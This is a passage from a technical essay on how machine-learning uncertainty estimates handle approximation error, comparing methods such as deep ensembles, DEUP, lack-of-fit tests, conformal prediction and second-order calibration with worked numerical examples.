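The ranges were more informative for tungsten. The share of new values outside the predicted range fell from 2% to 0.2% as the training set grew, and the method's predicted average error was 23% above the actual one. For the alloy, the method slightly underestimated how often large errors occur.

These surrogates are linear models, which their designers chose partly because they need little compute to run, but misfit can matter for networks too. A follow-up paper, *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025), applied the approach to MACE-MPA-0, a pretrained neural-network potential meant for a wide range of materials. The paper reports that the approach accurately predicted and bounded the errors in the network's energies across a large and varied materials database.

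Even when noise is low, approximation error is the largest source of uncertainty only if there is enough data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Coronary Microvascular Dysfunction using Angiography-based Data-driven Methods*, trained networks on simulated blood flow to estimate how well the heart's smallest vessels work. Each simulation took about 50 hours on 108 processor cores, so they ran only 600 for one condition and 100 for another. With so few examples, estimation error could easily be larger than approximation error.

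### Small models and large ones

Language models also differ in which source dominates. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* compares Chinchilla with the older model Gopher, which used a similar computing budget but had four times as many parameters and was trained on less than a quarter as many tokens. The table adds a hypothetical small model with Chinchilla's budget and uses the replication's constants throughout.

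| Parameters | Training tokens | Model term | Data term | Model term's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 28% |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 52% |
| 8 billion | 12.25 trillion | 0.173 | 0.034 | 84% |

The small model has the highest loss of the three. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often still train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because such models are cheap to run afterwards. The exact figures in the last row are doubtful, since 12 trillion tokens is far more data than was used to fit the Chinchilla formula, and the formula is least accurate for such unbalanced models. The direction is still clear, because more data lowers only the data term.

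Distillation, which trains a small student model to reproduce the probabilities of a larger teacher, doesn't remove the limit either. These probabilities carry more information than single tokens, so the student may get closer to the best function it can represent. But that function is the same whatever the student learns from. Even if the teacher were f*, distillation could remove at most the 0.034 nats in the last row of the table and would leave the 0.173. Most teachers are also imperfect, and the student may copy their errors.

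A heavily regularised network can behave like a smaller one, however many parameters it has. Fitting a scaling law cannot separate the error left by a fixed regularisation penalty from approximation error or entropy. Videau and colleagues, for example, used the same weight decay in all their runs, so any loss it caused that more data did not remove is part of either their model term or their E.

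## Which methods detect or report approximation error?

The scaling-law estimates are based on hundreds of training runs, but most users have only one trained model or a small ensemble. They want to know whether its uncertainty estimate covers errors from a poor fit. The most popular estimators either count these errors as noise or leave them out. The methods that detect them need something extra, such as held-out data, repeated measurements or an assumption about the true function.

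### Quantiles and certificates

For aleatoric uncertainty, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz train a network to output quantiles, using an asymmetric loss. For the 97.5% quantile, a prediction that is too low by 1 has a loss of 0.975, and one that is too high by 1 has a loss of 0.025. The average loss is lowest when 97.5% of outcomes fall below the prediction.

But the quantiles have to come from functions the model can represent, so misfit widens the interval between them. Suppose the outcome is sin(x) with no noise, and the model can output only one constant for each quantile. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are then −0.997 and 0.997. The interval is almost 2 wide, although x determines the outcome exactly.

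This interval would pass the usual test because it contains 95% of new outcomes, but comparing widths is more informative. On a dataset about concrete, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz found that 95% intervals from gradient boosting, an ensemble of decision trees, contained 93% of new outcomes and had an average width of 0.71. Intervals from their own network contained 94% and had an average width of 0.31. Much of the tree-based intervals' width was therefore avoidable, though the comparison doesn't show whether the model class or the training caused it.

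The certificates for epistemic uncertainty do not use the outcomes. With linear certificates and squared error, training finds the directions in which the network's features stay closest to zero across the training set. A new input scores high if its features are far from zero in those directions. For example, if two features are always equal in the training data, the certificate is their difference divided by √2. A new input with features 3 and 1 gets a squared score of 2. One with features 10 and 10 scores 0, even if such large values were rare in training. The score depends only on the features, so it is the same whether the network fits the outcomes at that input well or badly.

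### How much variation does an ensemble capture?

In principle, the disagreement within a deep ensemble reflects the randomness of training but not the choice of dataset. Jiménez and colleagues tested this on their curve with fast waves on the left. They drew 20 datasets from the known distribution and trained 10 networks from different random starts on each. The variance across all 200 predictions at an input, which they call the reference distribution's variance, includes both sources. They compared this variance with the disagreement within an ensemble of 10 networks trained on a single dataset.

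| Average variance of the prediction | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The deep ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 examples and about a third with 500. Training each network on a random resample of the dataset did not help here, although it should bring in some of the data variation that the ensemble misses.

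Jiménez and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles capture only the randomness of training. When they removed the part of the reference variance due to the data, the ensemble's variance was much closer to it. However, they also report that training randomness was the larger part at almost every input. If so, the ensemble probably missed some of the training randomness as well.

Their taxi data give a cleaner result. They split the 1.2 million trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The reference variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from training randomness and 0.0033 from the choice of subset. The deep ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, close to the variance from training randomness alone.

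In *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on neural operators, networks that map one function to another and can replace slow physics simulations. In one experiment, they combined 50 datasets with 15 random starts for each type of network. The random start often accounted for the largest share of the variation in overall error. When the training data recorded each output function at 75 or more points, an ensemble trained on one dataset usually estimated the distribution of overall error well, but its estimates for many individual test functions were unreliable.

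Yen and colleagues could calculate each network's error because they knew the right answers. In practice, a user can measure only how much the networks disagree, which leaves out any error they share. The variance of the reference distribution also leaves out shared error. On the synthetic curve, it fell as the datasets grew, even where the average prediction was still far from the truth. An estimator could therefore match the reference variance exactly without measuring any approximation error.

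### Predicting the error directly

Errors on held-out data do include misfit. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, use them to estimate the whole excess over the Bayes predictor's loss at each input. With a fixed training set, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Train the main model on the training set.
2. Calculate its loss on each example in a separate held-out set.
3. Train a second model, e(x), to predict these losses from the inputs.
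4. Subtract an estimate of the noise, a(x). The epistemic uncertainty is u(x) = e(x) − a(x).

The held-out set matters because a flexible model's errors on its training data are smaller than its errors on new data. When data arrive gradually, Lahlou and colleagues test the main model on each new example before adding that example to the training set. The second model then needs inputs that describe the current training set, such as the density of examples near x, because a large error at x usually shrinks once the main model has trained on x.

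In the sine example, the best line has an expected squared error of 0.313 at π/2, with 0.273 from misfit and the rest from noise. At 2.35, the expected squared error is 0.040, all from noise. Even if the second model learns these values perfectly, the result depends on the noise estimate.

| Noise estimate a(x) | u(x) at π/2 | u(x) at 2.35 |
|---|---|---|
| True noise variance, 0.040 | 0.273 | 0 |
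| Zero | 0.313 | 0.040 |
| One learned variance for all inputs, 0.236 | 0.077 | −0.196 |
| A learned variance for each input | 0 | 0 |

A learned variance is the worst choice for a(x) because it already contains the misfit, so subtracting it removes what DEUP is supposed to find. Lahlou and colleagues instead propose setting a(x) to zero if the process is known to have no noise, or estimating it from repeated outcomes at the same input. If neither is possible, they still use zero and treat the result as an upper bound. That bound is good enough for ranking inputs if the noise is similar everywhere, but otherwise the noisier inputs will rank too high.

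The DEUP paper tested the method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, used photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs, and treated the noise as zero. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was 0.426 for DEUP, 0.381 for a deep ensemble and 0.287 for Monte Carlo dropout. When an unfamiliar image was compared with a familiar one, DEUP and the ensemble each gave the unfamiliar image the higher uncertainty 93.3% of the time. The improvement in rank correlation is modest, and because the test relied on unfamiliar images, it is weak evidence that DEUP finds approximation error on familiar ones.

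Lahlou and colleagues also used DEUP to search for the maximum of the Ackley function, a standard test problem with many local peaks. The function has no noise, so a(x) = 0 is exact. With 10 inputs, the search guided by DEUP consistently reached the global maximum, while a search guided by the variance of a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over smooth functions) got stuck on local peaks.

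The second model can also fit poorly or have too little data. If the noise variance in a region is 0.04 and the squared misfit is 0.01, the squared error of a single outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Measuring the squared misfit with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 190 held-out outcomes from that region.

### The lack-of-fit test

The classical lack-of-fit test compares a model's errors with the spread of repeated measurements. Suppose someone measures a noisy sine curve twice at each of three inputs and fits a line through the origin. The best slope is 0.221.

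| Input | Measurements | Mean | Line's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.443 |
| 3 | 0.0 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.664 |

The squared distances between each measurement and the mean of its pair add up to 0.11. Each of the three pairs gives one independent comparison, so the estimated noise variance is 0.11/3 = 0.037. The squared distances between the means and the line add up to 1.74, counting each distance twice because there are two measurements at each input. Three means minus one fitted slope leaves two independent comparisons, so the variance estimate from the misfit is 1.74/2 = 0.87.

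If the true function were a line, the two estimates would be about equal. With normal noise, their ratio would then reach the observed 23.7 only about 1.5% of the time, so six measurements are enough to cast serious doubt on the line. A noise variance learned from the errors alone would be 0.31, more than eight times the estimate from the repeated measurements.

The exact test assumes a linear model and independent normal noise with constant variance. For a neural network, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how closely it can follow the training data, so it's better to use held-out measurements. If y₁ and y₂ are two independent held-out measurements at x, the product

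(y₁ − ĥ(x)) · (y₂ − ĥ(x))

has an expected value of exactly (f*(x) − ĥ(x))², because the noise in one measurement is unrelated to the noise in the other. In the sine example, measurements of 0.9 and 1.2 at π/2 and a prediction of 0.477 give 0.423 · 0.723 = 0.306, while the true squared misfit is 0.273. A single pair is unreliable, but the average over many pairs estimates the excess risk without a separate noise estimate.

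Both calculations detect misfit only at inputs with repeated measurements. If all the repeats were at 2.35, the line would look perfect. The repeats must also include every source of noise. Testing the same blood sample twice, for example, leaves out the variation between samples, and the calculations would count that variation as misfit. When no input occurs twice, close neighbours can serve as repeats if the true function barely changes between them. This works well with one input variable and dense data, but with hundreds of variables even the nearest neighbours are usually far apart.

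### Comparing simulated data with real data

A posterior predictive check doesn't need repeated measurements. The procedure Gopal describes for neural networks is to pick a network at random from the ensemble, use it to simulate an outcome for every input, and calculate a statistic of the simulated dataset. Repeating this many times shows the range of values the statistic takes under the model. If the value for the real data lies far outside that range, the model is wrong in some way.

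Gopal gives an example in which the usual calibration measure fails. A model assumes that outcomes are normal with variance 1 around an unknown mean, which is itself normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The averaged prediction is therefore normal with mean 0 and variance 2. If the real outcomes follow that distribution, the calibration error is zero, but no mean makes the model correct, because the model fixes the variance within a dataset at 1. A check on the sample variance would reveal this, since simulated datasets of 100 outcomes have a variance of about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14, while the real data have a variance of about 2.

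The choice of statistic is crucial when the model learns its noise level. In the sine example, datasets simulated from the best line with its learned variance of 0.236 have the same average squared error as the real data, so a check on that statistic passes. A better statistic is the average signed error for x between 1 and 2, a range that contains about 16 of 100 training points spread evenly from −π to π. The simulated average is close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.12, but the real one is about 0.50. The check works because averaging cancels the noise but not the misfit. However, the analyst has to guess where the line might be wrong.

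A model can also pass a check because its simulated values are widely spread. Gopal counts a check as failed only if the real value is more extreme than every simulated one. For inputs in a gap in the training data, both a dropout network and an ensemble passed a check on calibration error, but the simulated values covered a range of 1.32 for dropout and 0.40 for the ensemble. When a check fails, the cause may be the model class, the training or a change of distribution.

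### Adding a discrepancy function

Another approach is to include the misfit in the model. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan did this for scientific simulators with unknown parameters θ, such as a friction coefficient. In its simplest form, their model is

outcome = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise,

where δ is an unknown discrepancy function with a Gaussian process as its prior. The discrepancy can then account for a systematic misfit that a standard Bayesian model would count as noise.

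The discrepancy term δ(x) can also compensate for wrong parameters. If the simulator is a line through the origin and the truth is a sine curve, a slope of 0.304 with δ(x) = sin x − 0.304x fits perfectly, and so does a slope of 0.5 with δ(x) = sin x − 0.5x. The mean squared discrepancy is 0.196 for the slope of 0.304 and 0.322 for the slope of 0.5. Only the smallest possible discrepancy corresponds to the approximation error, but both combinations fit the data equally well, so the result depends on the prior.

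Both versions make the same predictions within the range of the data, so the ambiguity may not matter there. It matters if the slope has physical meaning or the analyst wants to extrapolate. Far from the data, a discrepancy with a typical prior returns to zero. At 2π, the predictions would therefore approach 1.91 with the smaller slope and 3.14 with the larger one, while the true value is 0. Separating the discrepancy from noise also requires an assumption, usually that δ is smooth. A discrepancy as irregular as Hüllermeier's number sequence would still look like noise.

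### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (Dewolf, 2024) describes a common version that sets aside some examples for calibration. With 99 calibration examples, the method sorts the model's absolute errors on them and uses the 90th smallest as the half-width of every interval. If a new example comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors. There is therefore a 90% chance that its error is among the 90 smallest, which means the outcome is inside the interval.

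This holds for any sample size and however badly the model fits, but only on average over calibration sets. For a given set of 99 examples, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The 90% is also an average over inputs. In Dewolf's example of predicting objects' weights, intervals with a half-width of 4 have the right coverage overall but are too narrow for heavy objects, whose errors exceed 4 about 18% of the time. Calibrating heavy and light objects separately would correct the coverage, but the intervals still wouldn't show why the errors for heavy objects are larger.

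The method cannot separate noise from misfit because it uses only the size of the errors, which combines the two. In another of Dewolf's examples, the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus normal noise with variance 1, both inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the model predicts x₁. The model's expected squared error is 1.33, of which 0.33 comes from ignoring x₂. If x₂ instead had no effect on the outcome, but the noise included an extra random number uniform on [0, 1], the errors would have the same distribution and the conformal intervals would be the same. The best possible correction would then be to add 0.5 to every prediction, which would reduce the expected squared error by only 0.25.

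### Can bias be estimated?

Jiménez and colleagues call a complete representation of epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally unattainable" because second-order methods have no access to the true distribution of outcomes. These methods therefore cannot include the distance between that distribution and the average prediction. Nodet and George likewise estimate only variance, because the bias depends on the unknown Bayes predictor.

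Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies that second-order models can still be trusted locally if they are epistemically calibrated. To check this for a yes-or-no outcome, one groups the inputs for which the model gives the same distribution of predictions. In each group, the average prediction should equal the share of inputs where the outcome is yes. Hoarau proves that this holds exactly when the epistemic estimate, which is the variance of the individual predictions, equals their average squared distance from that share.

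The second condition sounds like a test of the variance, but it isn't. If the predictions in a group have mean m and variance v, and the observed share is p, their average squared distance from p is

v + (m − p)².

This equals v whenever m = p, whatever v is. Suppose the outcome is yes for half of the inputs in a group. An ensemble of two networks that predict 0.4 and 0.6 has a variance of 0.01, and one whose networks predict 0.1 and 0.9 has a variance of 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated in this sense, though the second reports 16 times as much epistemic uncertainty as the first.

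A model can also be epistemically calibrated despite a large approximation error. In the XOR problem, every logistic regression in an ensemble predicts 50% for all inputs, and half of the labels are 1, so the ensemble is epistemically calibrated with zero variance even though the inputs determine every label. Hoarau acknowledges that Jiménez and colleagues measure bias against the true probability at each input, while epistemic calibration uses the average over inputs that receive the same predictions. "Locally" therefore refers to such a group of inputs, not a single input.

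Misfit affects epistemic calibration if it makes the predicted shares wrong. In Hoarau's experiments, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on two classes separated by a straight boundary. On yes-or-no tasks made from CIFAR-10, it was the second worst calibrated of the methods the measure was designed for, ahead of only the random forest. Hoarau attributes this poor result to logistic regression's straight boundaries.

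*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee et al., 2026) uses a stricter definition that does test the variance. Among inputs that receive the same mean prediction and epistemic variance, that epistemic variance must equal the variance of the true probabilities. Estimating the variance of the true probabilities requires two independent labels for each input. If the true probability of label 1 is p, both labels are 1 with probability p², so pairs of labels contain information about the spread of p that single labels do not.

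The XOR ensemble fails this test. The true probability is 0 for half of the inputs and 1 for the other half, so both labels are 1 for half of the inputs. If every label were a fair coin toss, both would be 1 for only a quarter of the inputs. The variance of the true probabilities is 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25, but the ensemble reports zero. Ciosek and colleagues also show how to replace the reported variance with an estimate of the correct one. They first add a little random noise to the model's outputs, because without such smoothing the calibration error may be impossible to estimate even with unlimited data. The estimation error then shrinks roughly inversely with the square root of the number of label pairs, so reducing it tenfold requires about 100 times as many pairs.

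So bias can be estimated, but not from the spread of a model's own predictions. Jiménez and colleagues grant that methods that predict the loss, such as DEUP, are robust to bias, and they advise users to assess bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. Their claim is convincing for second-order methods trained on ordinary data with one outcome per input, but it doesn't rule out an estimate based on repeated outcomes. The corrected variance for XOR is such an estimate, but it applies to the whole group and does not show which inputs have label 1. It also does not separate approximation error from other reasons why the model gives different inputs the same prediction, such as a lack of training data.

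The table lists how each method treats approximation error and what it needs beyond ordinary training data.

| Method | Effect of approximation error | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression, learned variance | counted as noise | nothing more |
| Orthonormal certificates | left out | nothing more |
| Deep ensemble | left out of the disagreement | several networks |
| Reference distribution | left out | many datasets and networks |
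| DEUP | included with other avoidable error | held-out data and a noise estimate |
| Lack-of-fit test | detected at the repeated inputs | repeated measurements |
| Posterior predictive check | detected if the statistic responds to it | a well-chosen statistic |
| Discrepancy function | modelled, but mixed with the parameters | a prior for the discrepancy |
| Conformal prediction | widens the intervals | calibration data |
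| Epistemic calibration (Hoarau) | detected only if predicted shares are wrong | labelled test data |
| Second-order calibration (Ciosek and colleagues) | included with other avoidable error, by group | two labels per input |
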